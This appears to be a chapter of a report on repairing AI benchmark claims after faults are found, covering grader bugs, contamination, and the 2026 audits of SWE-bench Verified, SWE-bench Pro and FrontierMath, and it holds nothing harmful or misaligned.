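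Regrading the saved answers would be better than dropping the tasks, because the bug may not have affected tasks at random. If it affected only tasks with long answers, the 58.9% describes performance only on tasks with short ones, so the claim is narrower in scope as well as smaller. Regrading could also restore A's lead. If we again crudely assume independence, A would need to solve about 34 more of the 100 tasks than B to be two standard errors ahead overall.

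### The usual faults

The same bug can defeat one claim, weaken another and leave a third unaffected, so the remedy depends on the claim as well as the fault. But some remedies are much more common than others.

| Fault | Repair | What usually falls | What may stand | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data | None | Every claim that needs the data | Claims with separate evidence that someone else has checked | Retraction |
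| Grader bug | Regrade the answers, or drop the affected tasks | Scores and rankings that relied on the bug | Whatever holds on properly graded tasks | Correction, downgrade or withdrawal, depending on the new result |
| Contamination | Drop the leaked tasks | The published score as a measure of ability on new tasks | A score on the clean tasks | Downgrade; withdrawal if nobody can tell which tasks leaked |
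| Untuned baseline | Tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method | The size of the improvement, or all of it | The new method's own score | Suspension of the comparison, then downgrade or withdrawal |
| Too few runs | Reanalyse, or test more cases | The claim that there is a difference | The raw counts | Withdrawal of the claimed difference |
| Two different measures compared | Put both systems on one measure | The comparison | Each figure, under its proper name | Withdrawal of the comparison |
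| Sound result, inflated conclusion | Rewrite the conclusion | The conclusion | The result | Downgrade |

A claim based on invented data fails at step 2, because there is no real data to recompute it from. A paper with one invented experiment and two that look genuine is harder to judge. The other two could in principle stand by themselves, but accepting them means trusting someone who has already lied. The authors should withdraw them too unless someone independent can trace them to the original records.

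Selective reporting can also fail the honesty check, even when all the data are real. If Alder ran Heron 2 twenty times and published only the best score, that score misleads readers about how the model usually performs. Unlike invented data, this fault can be fixed by publishing all twenty runs.

A grader bug may be harmless to a ranking if it affects both models equally. If the faulty grader had credited A and B with 60 each on the affected tasks, dropping those tasks would leave A's lead at 70 tasks. A benchmark can also contain broken tasks, which is a problem for everyone who has published a score on it.

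The drop in score after removing leaked tasks doesn't always measure how much the model memorised. Heron 2 passed 96% of its 150 leaked tasks and 76% of the rest, but some of that gap may be because the leaked tasks were easier. Alder could check by running a model that wasn't trained on them. If that model also did 20 points better on the 150, memorisation would explain little of Heron 2's gap. When two models are compared, each may have been trained on different tasks, so dropping only the tasks leaked to one would leave the other with an unfair advantage.

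An untuned baseline is a problem when researchers try fifty settings for their own method but run the older method once, on its default settings. An eight-point improvement might then come from the tuning alone. The new method's score is unaffected, but nobody knows what the older method would have scored with the same tuning. The authors should suspend the comparison until someone tunes the older method too, which may take only days for a small experiment. They can downgrade the claim if the gap shrinks to two points and the evidence for it is still good, but they should withdraw the claim if the gap disappears.

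When a conclusion overstates correct results, the numbers don't need to be recalculated. Jing calls one version of this "standing substitution", in which people treat a genuine pass on a limited test as enough to establish something stronger. Jing applies the term only when the original evaluation is valid, the later claim is stronger and depends mainly on that evaluation, nobody has added the evidence needed to support it, and the original limits no longer restrict the claim. In Jing's example, every citation in a historical report is genuine, but the main causal argument merely repeats another scholar's without going back to the evidence against it. The citation check is sound, but it doesn't establish the report as a historical interpretation.

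Jing's paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. Its conditions still help in choosing a remedy, because they distinguish an inflated conclusion from an invalid evaluation. If the original evaluation was invalid, rewriting the conclusion isn't enough. The conditions also allow authors to make the stronger claim if they add the missing evidence.

### A code-review study that lost its main result

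In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (September 2026), Kwon applied checks like these to their own work. The study tested whether AI code-review tools find more faults if they take a second look. Kwon planted defects in eight program files and ran each of four methods three times per file, for 24 runs per method. One method made a single pass, two made a second pass, and the fourth was an outside tool called octo. In one of the two-pass methods, the AI reviewers also saw a list of findings from a different family of models.

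The raw counts appeared to favor the two-pass methods. Two passes without a shared list found the planted defect in 22 runs, compared with 14 for the single pass. Two passes with the list found it in 18, compared with 9 for octo. Both differences had p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods did not actually differ.

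| Comparison | Runs that found the defect | p-value, counting 24 independent runs | p-value, counting 8 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes without the list v one pass | 22 v 14 | 0.017 | 0.0625 |
| Two passes with the list v octo | 18 v 9 | 0.019 | 0.109 |
| Two passes with the list v one pass | 18 v 14 | 0.359 | 0.500 |
| Two passes without the list v with it | 22 v 18 | 0.245 | 0.500 |

The 24 runs weren't independent, so treating them as separate evidence is a bit like asking eight people the same question three times and reporting a survey of 24. A method that finds a defect once will probably find it again in the same file. Of the 32 combinations of file and method, 21 either succeeded all three times or failed all three times.

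Kwon's cluster correction made the file the unit of analysis. In the 22-to-14 comparison, two passes did better on five files and the methods tied on three. If neither method were really better, each of those five differences could just as easily have gone the other way. Of the 32 equally likely outcomes, only two are as lopsided as the real one, with all five files favouring the same method. That gives a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, so the result is no longer significant. Kwon also found that correcting for the number of comparisons alone would raise both promising p-values to 0.068.

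Kwon changed the method of analysis after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for suspicion. But the change went against Kwon's own hypothesis, and Kwon printed the old p-values beside the new ones. The paper also gives the results for every file, so readers can check the correction by hand.

Kwon withdrew the claim that a second pass catches twice as many defects, but didn't claim instead that it makes no difference, because eight files are too few to show that. Even if a second pass never did worse on any file, it would have to do better on about 80% of them for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If it did better on 60%, Kwon would need 12 files for the same chance. Repeated runs on the same eight files wouldn't substitute for the additional four.

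The gap was also suspect because the two methods with a second pass used identical stored prompts for their first pass, yet one found the defect in 15 runs at that stage and the other in 20. The second pass added only three runs to the 15 and two to the 20, all in a single file. So most of the eight-run lead in the 22-to-14 comparison existed before the second pass began.

Kwon dropped another comparison altogether because it measured different things for the two systems. The draft reported "coverage" of 68.5% for Kwon's own system and 92.6% for octo, with a p-value below 0.001. The 68.5% was the share of findings that passed a verification stage inside Kwon's system, while the 92.6% was the share of octo's findings on which a separate scoring model could return a verdict. Octo has no such verification stage, so a better statistical test couldn't have made the comparison valid.

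Kwon's system reached 99.4% on the scoring model's measure, which would reverse the ranking. Kwon reports the figure but declines to claim a win. That seems right, because Kwon had to extract octo's findings from ordinary prose afterward, and the extraction may have affected how many of them the scoring model could check.

Two numbers can also have the same name and still measure different things. Kwon writes the reported error rate of a reviewing tool as

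$$\hat{\epsilon}(\pi) = \frac{|\{x \in K(\pi) : e(x) = 1\}|}{|K(\pi)|},$$

where $\pi$ is the tool's policy for keeping or dropping findings, $K(\pi)$ is the set it keeps, and $e(x)$ is 1 if finding $x$ is wrong. Suppose a tool makes 100 comments and 20 are wrong, an error rate of 20%. If it deletes 30 comments, 15 of them wrong, its error rate falls to 5 out of 70, or about 7%. It hasn't become any better at reviewing code, and it has thrown away 15 correct comments. Kwon admits that the point is nearly trivial, but it is easy to miss when one tool deletes its doubtful findings and a rival keeps them.

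Other claims survived in narrower form. Kwon first thought that showing the reviewers another model's list caused the improvement, but dropped that explanation because the method without the list found more defects. The remaining claim is that the study did not find any additional effect of sharing the list. "A second pass does not subtract" became the claim that, in this sample, the second pass lost no planted defect that the first had found.

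One failure belongs at step 6. In a side experiment, Kwon had counted how many findings two AI systems shared and how many were unique to each, but the counts didn't add up to the recorded totals. The lists of findings behind the counts were gone, and a new run would have produced different findings, so Kwon dropped the breakdown and kept the broader observation that each system had found things the other missed.

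An early draft also shows how step 2 can go wrong. Kwon wrote that 113 findings had vanished without a record, then discovered that a log file accounted for all of them. The findings came from runs that had crashed or couldn't be cross-checked. People should look everywhere evidence might be before declaring that it doesn't exist.

This is a single-author preprint that tests files the author made, so it is weak evidence about AI code review in general. Kwon didn't attach the advance plans or scoring scripts, and will not release three of those files. Most of the withdrawals came in the week before the paper's date, so Kwon mainly withdrew claims from drafts. The preprint is still an unusually detailed record of how one dataset supported less and less as its author checked it.

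### Does a serious error show that the authors were careless?

Some readers will find this test too forgiving. They will argue that authors who made one serious mistake were probably careless and made others that nobody has found yet, so the whole paper should be retracted.

An error in one result is a good reason to check the rest of a paper, but it doesn't show that the rest is wrong. Suppose half of all teams are careful and get 5% of their results wrong, while the other half are careless and get 30% wrong. Before anyone checks, the chance that a given result is wrong is 17.5%. If a check of one result finds an error, there is an 86% chance that the team is careless, and the chance that any other result of theirs is wrong rises to about 26%. Most of their other results are still likely to be right. The risk is greater if the results share code, because a bug in a common grader could affect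 all of them, while a mistyped figure in one table is unlikely to.

COPE and ICMJE also reject carelessness as a sufficient reason for retraction. COPE counts "naive mistakes" among the causes of unreliable work, but doesn't treat retraction as a punishment for them. ICMJE allows journals to retract and republish a paper, which would make no sense if one serious mistake disqualified everything else in it.

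Fraud is different because it undermines trust in evidence that readers can't check themselves, so ICMJE lets it cast doubt on an author's earlier papers too. Many honest errors can have a similar effect. If every table someone checks is wrong, an editor may reasonably lose confidence in the others and retract the paper, as COPE's 2025 guidelines allow.

Kwon's paper is a fair test of this reply because its appendix has 37 entries, most of them about mistakes or changes of wording, which might suggest carelessness, honesty or both. Either way, the cluster-corrected p-values are credible because anyone can recompute them from the printed results, while claims that depend on the unreleased scoring scripts are less credible.

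### Can authors save any claim by shrinking it?

The opposite worry is that authors will never have to withdraw a claim because they can keep weakening it. "A beats B" could become "A beats B on some tasks", then "A beat B on at least one task on the day we tested it". The last version is almost certainly true but too weak to be useful.

The test has to limit this kind of retreat, so the fault should determine how the claim is narrowed. In the 1,000-task example, the developers drop 100 tasks because the grader was broken on them. If they then searched the other 900 for a category where A had a clear lead, they would probably find one by chance. A claim such as "A beats B on database tasks" would be new, and they would need new tasks to test it.

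The smaller claim must also be one that some result could have contradicted. "Both models solve more than half" meets this test, because either could have scored 45%. No score on the benchmark could contradict "A may be better than B in some circumstances", so authors left with a sentence like that should withdraw the claim.

The final test is whether the smaller claim still answers the paper's original question, which is again the main-findings test from COPE's 2019 guidelines. If the 1,000-task paper was called "Model A outperforms Model B", its main finding is gone, and the finding that both models solve more than half the tasks doesn't replace it. A journal should retract the paper, and the developers could publish the corrected scores under a title that fits them.

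Kwon's surviving claim about the second pass has little content. The first pass had found the defect in 15 runs with one method and 20 with the other, and the second pass lost none of them. Even if the 15 runs were independent, which they weren't, zero losses would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 18%. Kwon accepts that the claim describes only one sample and doesn't offer it as a contribution of the paper.

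The first draft's title said that the method doubled the detection of planted defects. Its replacement, "A Second Pass Does Not Subtract", repeated a claim that Kwon had already withdrawn in the body of the paper. That title stayed for five days, and anyone who saw only the title during that time would have seen only the stronger claim.

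## What happens to published scores when the benchmark is faulty?

The old scores usually stay published. A fault in a benchmark affects every score reported on it, often in papers and announcements that whoever found the fault can't edit. That person or group can stop using the benchmark, withdraw a recommendation of it, or repair it and test the models again. Each of these happened to a prominent benchmark in 2026, and the three cases show how much readers can still learn from scores on a faulty test.

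### OpenAI stops reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Its tasks come from resolved problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy a set of hidden tests. Many of these tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each. In August 2024, OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

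Developers soon routinely quoted Verified scores when they released a model. Then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the models or the tasks had caused the slowdown. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every fault they reported.

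They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test, for example, checked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a working repair that used another name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

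The 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that the auditors reviewed. Those 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the full benchmark of 500. The true share is at least that high, because the auditors didn't review the other 362 tasks. Those tasks probably contain fewer faults of this kind, since o3 solved them reliably and would seldom have passed a test that rejects most correct repairs. They could easily have the opposite fault, tests so lax that a bad repair passes.

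The same confusion can arise with other benchmarks. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of MMLU, a broad exam for language models. The review found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, but in only 6.49% of questions across the exam.

OpenAI also looked for contamination by using GPT-5 to test three other models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 prompted each model about every task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 had access to the original repair, a separate judge model checked the worst cases to make sure that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem report. Gemini did this from a task's ID alone.

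OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks had leaked, so nobody can use this audit to drop them and recompute the scores. It does report that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff had considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the total gain over the previous six months. Older models may have solved some of the 31 too, but the comparison shows that nobody could trust much of the recent progress.

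OpenAI concluded that higher scores on Verified no longer reflected better software development. It stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It announced no change to the scores it had already published, so they remain a record of how each model did on a partly broken and partly leaked test.

### OpenAI retracts its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks also come from the history of real software projects, but they are longer and more realistic. OpenAI had checked Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. However, OpenAI did not describe a comparable audit of Pro's tests.

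That audit came later, after the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it worked like this:

1. An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that a competent programmer could work out. A researcher then made the final judgement and counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
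3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis, and they counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's headline estimate, that about 30% of the tasks are broken, lies between the two counts. It comes from one company and depends heavily on the filter. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It could also be lower, because the engineers knew the filter had flagged every task they saw and could read its reasons before settling on a label.

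Some faults lower scores and one inflates them. Tasks are too hard when the tests insist on unstated details, or when the prompt omits requirements that the tests enforce or points the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes, which makes the task too easy. The two reviews disagree most about this last fault, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents and researcher chose in only 4.1%.

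In July 2026 OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro, less than five months after making it. It advised developers to examine their results carefully but didn't ask anyone to withdraw a score.

### How far can broken tasks move a score?

"Examine carefully" isn't much to go on, but a little algebra can make the advice more definite. Suppose that a share $b$ of the tasks is broken. If a model scores $v$ on the sound tasks and $w$ on the broken ones, its reported score is

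$$s = (1-b)v + bw, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{s - bw}{1-b}.$$

Readers want to know $v$. They have $s$ and an estimate of $b$, but not $w$, the share of broken tasks the model passes. Since $w$ must lie between 0 and 1, they can still put limits on $v$.

With 30% of Pro's tasks broken, the model with the best score, 80.3%, did worst on the sound tasks if it passed every broken one. In that case, 30 of its 80.3 points came from broken tasks and the other 50.3 came from the 70% that are sound, so it solved 50.3/70, or 71.9%, of the sound tasks. The earlier model, which scored 23.3%, did best on the sound tasks if it failed every broken one. It then solved 23.3/70, or 33.3%, of the sound tasks. Even under these assumptions, which give the smallest possible gain, scores on sound tasks rose by about 39 points.

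That conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure of 30%:

| Share of tasks assumed broken | Newer model on sound tasks | Older model on sound tasks | Smallest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (agents and researcher) | At least 72.9% | At most 32.1% | About 41 points |
| 30% (OpenAI's estimate) | At least 71.9% | At most 33.3% | About 39 points |
| 34.1% (engineers) | At least 70.1% | At most 35.3% | About 35 points |
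| 39.1% (every flagged task) | At least 67.6% | At most 38.3% | About 29 points |

To compare any two models A and B, subtract one equation from the other:

$$v_A - v_B = \frac{(s_A - s_B) - b(w_A - w_B)}{1-b}.$$

Since $w_A - w_B$ can't exceed 1, A's lead is certain to survive only if it is larger than the share of broken tasks. The 57-point rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is certain to survive if fewer than 57% of Pro's tasks are broken. A 7-point lead might not survive if 30% of them are.

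A smaller lead could disappear if the broken tasks were excluded. Suppose A passes 80% of Pro's 731 tasks and B passes 73%, which puts A ahead by about 51 tasks. Roughly 219 tasks are broken, and if A passed 60 more of those than B did, then B passed more of the sound tasks. This could happen if A had memorised unstated details that the tests require, though it may be unlikely for any particular pair of models. If both did equally well on the broken tasks, A really is ahead, but the published scores alone can't show whether they did.

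If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because solving every sound task would still leave it 10.3 points short. Perhaps it benefited from lax tests or leaked answers, or perhaps some of the "broken" tasks are only unclear and a good model can guess what the tests want. The first two explanations would count against the score, but the last would suggest that the 30% estimate is too high.

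At least 16% of the tasks in Verified are broken, so a six-point gain is far from certain to remain once those tasks are fixed or removed. That supports OpenAI's decision to stop treating small gains as progress. It doesn't justify ignoring all the benchmark's past scores, since a model that scored 20% was clearly worse at these tasks than one that scores 80%.

These limits account only for broken tasks. A model may also have memorised answers to the sound ones, which would make $v$ misleading. Some of the gain on Pro could also come from better harnesses. But anyone with a list of the broken tasks and each model's stored results could drop those tasks and calculate $v$ directly, without rerunning any model. By OpenAI's estimate, about 512 tasks would remain, slightly more than Verified had.

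### Epoch AI repairs FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had the largest known share of faulty problems of the three, and only it remained in use. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built it and tests models on it, kept most of the problems private. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Each model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a grader compares that answer with the correct one.

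According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch estimated when it released the benchmark that 7% of the problems contained errors. It planned to collect errors as they were found and make periodic repairs.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one such repair, made in January 2026 to two faulty Tier 4 problems. In one, the grader was wrong, so Epoch regraded the answers it had on file and gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so the old answers could not be used. Epoch corrected the statement and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it. Epoch then adjusted the scores and gave the benchmark a new version number.

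Leaving the weaker models out of the rerun was a reasonable way to save effort, since one of the 48 private problems can change a score by only about two points. If dozens of problems had been faulty, leaving those models out would have biased the ranking in favour of the models that were rerun.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It said it believed most of the flags were correct and would publish new scores after humans had checked them. Much like a journal issuing an expression of concern, Epoch AI cautioned readers about the scores a month before the correct ones were available.

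Version 2 followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these totals:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Errors affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. That is six times the original estimate of 7%, but the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The 7% covered fatal ambiguities and faults in the answer or the grader, while the 42% covers every error that Epoch addressed. The May figure of "about a third" is probably a fairer comparison, and it is still nearly five times the original estimate. Initial estimates of a benchmark's error rate deserve some suspicion, even when they come from the experts who made the benchmark.

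The repair raised scores sharply. On the old Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro set a record by solving 15 of 48 private problems (31%), according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. After the next major release, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that all models combined had solved 20 problems (42%) across all runs. In June, The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.54% on the repaired Tier 4. That is 24 of the 41 remaining private problems.

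So one model solved more of the smaller, repaired set than all models together had solved of the original. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch's count of 20 may not include a run by GPT-5.4 Pro. But a difference this large is hard to explain unless faults in the benchmark caused many of the old failures.

The faults in FrontierMath mostly made models look worse than they were, so the claims that most need downgrading are those about what models couldn't do. When GPT-5 was current, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, even with many more attempts. Some of the remaining 30% may have been problems where a right answer was marked wrong because the answer on file was wrong. The 70% ceiling is now best read as an estimate for the problems before they were repaired. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 82.46% on the repaired Tiers 1–3 doesn't refute that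 estimate, because GPT-5.4 Pro is a later model.

Epoch kept the old scores on a page with "v1, old" in its title and linked to it from the new one. This lets readers check what an earlier claim was based on, but it also leaves them with two easily confused sets of scores for benchmarks with almost the same name. For instance, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* contrasts Fable 5's 88% on version 2 of Tier 4 with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 earlier in the year, without giving the older score's version.

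If the older score came from version 1, some of the 78-point gap is due to the repair, but most of it would remain. About 38% of the old Tier 4 problems had errors, so a model that scored 10% could have solved at most 16% of the sound ones (10% ÷ 0.62).

### When should a benchmark be deprecated?

Journal editors have no authority over benchmarks, and until recently there was little guidance on when to abandon one. San Joaquin and colleagues offer seven criteria based on a literature review.

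| Criterion | What has gone wrong | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are so close to the ceiling that further gains reveal little | Arguably SWE-bench Verified |
| Contamination | Models have memorised tasks or answers | SWE-bench Verified |
| Statistical bias | Models can exploit an imbalance in the answers, such as a test where "nothing wrong" is nearly always right | None of the three |
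| High annotation error rate | Too many tasks, labels or answers are wrong | All three |
| Task obsolescence | The skill no longer matters, or models have mastered it | None of the three |
| Invalidated assumptions | The benchmark depends on a simplification that doesn't hold | Arguably both versions of SWE-bench |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of a task or label has changed over time | None of the three |

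They deliberately set no thresholds and compare the criteria to case law, in which people learn from precedents. They say partial deprecation, which they also call upgrading, may suit contamination and statistical bias. It keeps the valid parts of a benchmark and fixes or drops the rest. Obsolete tasks and invalid assumptions typically call for full deprecation. For annotation errors, the choice depends on how common and serious they are, and a benchmark with a substantial share of flawed data may need full deprecation.

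The 2026 cases don't fit that last piece of advice well, because the share of faulty tasks didn't decide the outcome. FrontierMath remained in use despite errors in 42% of its problems, while Pro lost its recommendation because about 30% of its tasks were faulty. The known faults in Verified affected only 16% of the benchmark.

Two other things seem to have mattered more, and one was whether anyone could repair the tasks. Epoch could correct 135 problems because mathematics problems have definite answers, and the corrected problems were still a fair test because Epoch had kept most of them private. Repairing Verified's tests would not have helped with the answers models had already memorised.

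The errors also seem to have different causes. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote Pro's original reports and tests to collaborate, often after long discussions, and never meant them as self-contained exam questions. Such a test may accept only the repair its author had in mind. If so, Pro's faults come from how people make such benchmarks, and correcting individual tasks won't prevent the same faults in the next set. This is close to what San Joaquin and colleagues call an invalid assumption, which supports full deprecation. FrontierMath's problems were written for the benchmark, so its errors look more like ordinary mistakes.

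Pro could still have been a candidate for partial deprecation, since most of its tasks passed OpenAI's filter. OpenAI instead called for new benchmarks by experienced software developers. That is sensible for testing future models, but it doesn't help readers compare models that already have scores. A filtered version of Pro would help them until the new benchmarks are ready.

San Joaquin and colleagues also list what a deprecation report should contain. It should give:

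- the reasons and the evidence for them
- the version and the parts of the benchmark affected
- a timetable
- an alternative, if there is one
- instructions for interpreting past results
- a contact, and a way to get access to the old benchmark for research

OpenAI's two announcements give strong evidence of what was wrong but weak guidance on how to treat past results. Epoch's changelog gives the number of problems changed but not what was wrong with them, though its version numbers, archived page and new scores leave little doubt about how to treat the old scores. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest a helpful default for everyone else, which is to assume that a score used the old version if the developer reported it before the new one came out.

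Recommending a replacement for a faulty benchmark is risky. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote an imaginary example of a report, dated May 2025, based on real faults in the original SWE-bench. In it, they recommended switching to SWE-bench Verified. Nine months later, OpenAI abandoned Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then had to retract that recommendation as well. Anyone who names a replacement should first audit it as thoroughly as the benchmark it replaces, or at least say that nobody has.

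The framework's appeals process would let a benchmark's makers contest a decision. They would get a named contact, a deadline for an answer and the chance to propose partial deprecation instead. A board of independent experts would add some accountability. None of the three cases had such a process. It would have mattered most for Pro, where OpenAI judged a benchmark made by others. Pro's makers might have argued for dropping the broken tasks and keeping the rest.

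### Who should decide?

OpenAI sells coding models, so it had a commercial interest in the results of both its audits. San Joaquin and colleagues observe that AI companies have little incentive to abandon a benchmark on which their models look good. Companies could also be too quick to fault a benchmark when their models score poorly. Even an honest audit can favour the company conducting it if it starts from the tasks that company's own models failed.

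Removing faulty tasks can bias a comparison if a company checks only the tasks its own model failed. For example, two companies' models might each pass 80 of 100 tasks. If one company reviews its model's 20 failures, it might find that 10 of those tasks have unfair tests, and the rival's model might have passed all 10. Dropping them raises the company's score to 89% (80 of 90) and lowers the rival's to 78% (70 of 90). The tie becomes an 11-point lead, even though every fault was real. The tasks that only the rival's model failed may include just as many unfair tests, but nobody checked them.

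OpenAI's audit of Verified started from the failures of its own model, so a new ranking based on it would have been biased in that model's favor. OpenAI didn't publish one. It stopped using the benchmark, which it had created, and published evidence that its own GPT-5.2 had seen some of the answers. After auditing Pro, OpenAI retracted its own advice. These admissions make it less likely that OpenAI was seeking an advantage, but they don't rule it out, because a company may also find it convenient to drop a benchmark once progress on it has stalled.

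A fairer way to choose questions for review is to use the results of many models from many companies. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that do well overall should usually do better on each question. When strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong, and experts should look at that question first.

This approach would miss some faults, such as a wrong answer key that causes every model to fail a question, because strong and weak models would do equally badly. It may also flag a sound question that requires an unusual skill, so experts would still have to make the final judgement. But unlike a list of o3's failures, it doesn't rely on a single company's model.

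Epoch doesn't sell models, but its independence is also limited. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, owns the problems it commissioned. Epoch can test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Outsiders therefore can't freely repeat the review that changed 42% of the benchmark.

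OpenAI also has exclusive access to 28 of the original Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch found no sign that this access helped GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the others. However, the comparison used the original problems, whose errors may not have been spread evenly between the two groups.

San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting outsiders such as safety institutes, industry panels and regulators deprecate a benchmark when its makers won't or can't, for instance because their funding has run out. They suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Companies that sell models in the EU would then have to update their model reports by a deadline. This would deal with the old scores directly, which neither of OpenAI's announcements did. It would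 also give one regulator a lot of influence over how everyone measures AI, so the right of appeal would be essential.

Who audits a public benchmark matters less than whether others can check the audit. A company with an interest in the outcome can still do a useful audit if it publishes its verdict on every task, because rivals have a strong incentive to look for mistakes. Outsiders can't check an audit of a private benchmark this way, because the tasks have to stay secret. So an independent reviewer with access to the tasks should confirm the changes before anyone relies on the new scores, and the company that owns the tasks shouldn't be able to refuse the review.

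## How much weaker should a downgraded claim become?

A downgraded claim should be as strong as the remaining evidence allows. Rescoring a repaired benchmark gives a new score, but the claim's margin of error, the conditions under which it holds and the authors' stated confidence may also need to change, even if the score does not.

### Four ways to reduce a claim

| Way | Alder's original wording | Reduced wording | When to use it |
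|---|---|---|---|
| Change the number | Heron 2 repairs 82% of faults | Heron 2 repairs 76% of faults | The error has a known size |
| Widen the interval | 82%, give or take 3.4 points | 76%, give or take 4.5 points | There are fewer data than the claim assumed |
| Narrow the conditions | Heron 2 repairs software faults | Heron 2 repairs faults in short Python programs | The evidence covers fewer situations than the claim |
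| Lower the stated certainty | Heron 2 repairs three in four faults | Heron 2 probably repairs three in four faults | There is a real doubt that nobody can put a number on |

One correction can require several changes to a claim. When Alder drops the 150 leaked tasks, the score falls. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) also widens, from ±3.4 points to ±4.5, because only 350 tasks remain.

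That interval covers only the chance variation in which tasks ended up in the test. If Alder suspects that its checker accepts some bad repairs but hasn't investigated, it can't convert that suspicion into percentage points. It should then say that the figure is less certain, and why.

Authors can often choose between narrowing a claim's conditions and lowering its certainty. "Heron 2 repaired 76% of the clean tasks on this benchmark" is almost beyond dispute. "Heron 2 can repair about three-quarters of the faults in commercial software" is a guess based on the same evidence. Both are honest if Alder labels the second as a guess. But Alder shouldn't restrict the claim to the benchmark and also call it doubtful because the benchmark is unlike commercial software, since the restriction already accounts for that difference.

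### How medicine rates certainty

Medicine has a standard method for the fourth kind of reduction, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which sorts the evidence for a claim into four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts evidence from randomised trials at high and evidence from other studies of treatments at low. Randomised trials start higher because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike, whereas in other studies the people who got the treatment may have been healthier to begin with.

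Reviewers then look for five kinds of problem and lower the rating by one level for a serious concern or two for a very serious one, according to *Obstetric, foetal and neonatal outcomes in adolescent pregnancy in sub-Saharan Africa*, the plan for a medical review. They can also raise the rating of good non-randomised studies, but rarely do. The definitions below follow another such plan, *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings*. The AI examples are not part of GRADE.

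| Reason to lower the rating | Meaning | Example from AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Systematic error in the design, conduct or analysis of a study | A grader that favours one company's style of answer |
| Imprecision | So few data that chance could have moved the result a lot | A comparison on eight files |
| Inconsistency | Studies that disagree unpredictably | Two teams get opposite rankings from similar tests |
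| Indirectness | Evidence about different people, treatments, comparisons or outcomes from those in the claim | A test of last year's model |
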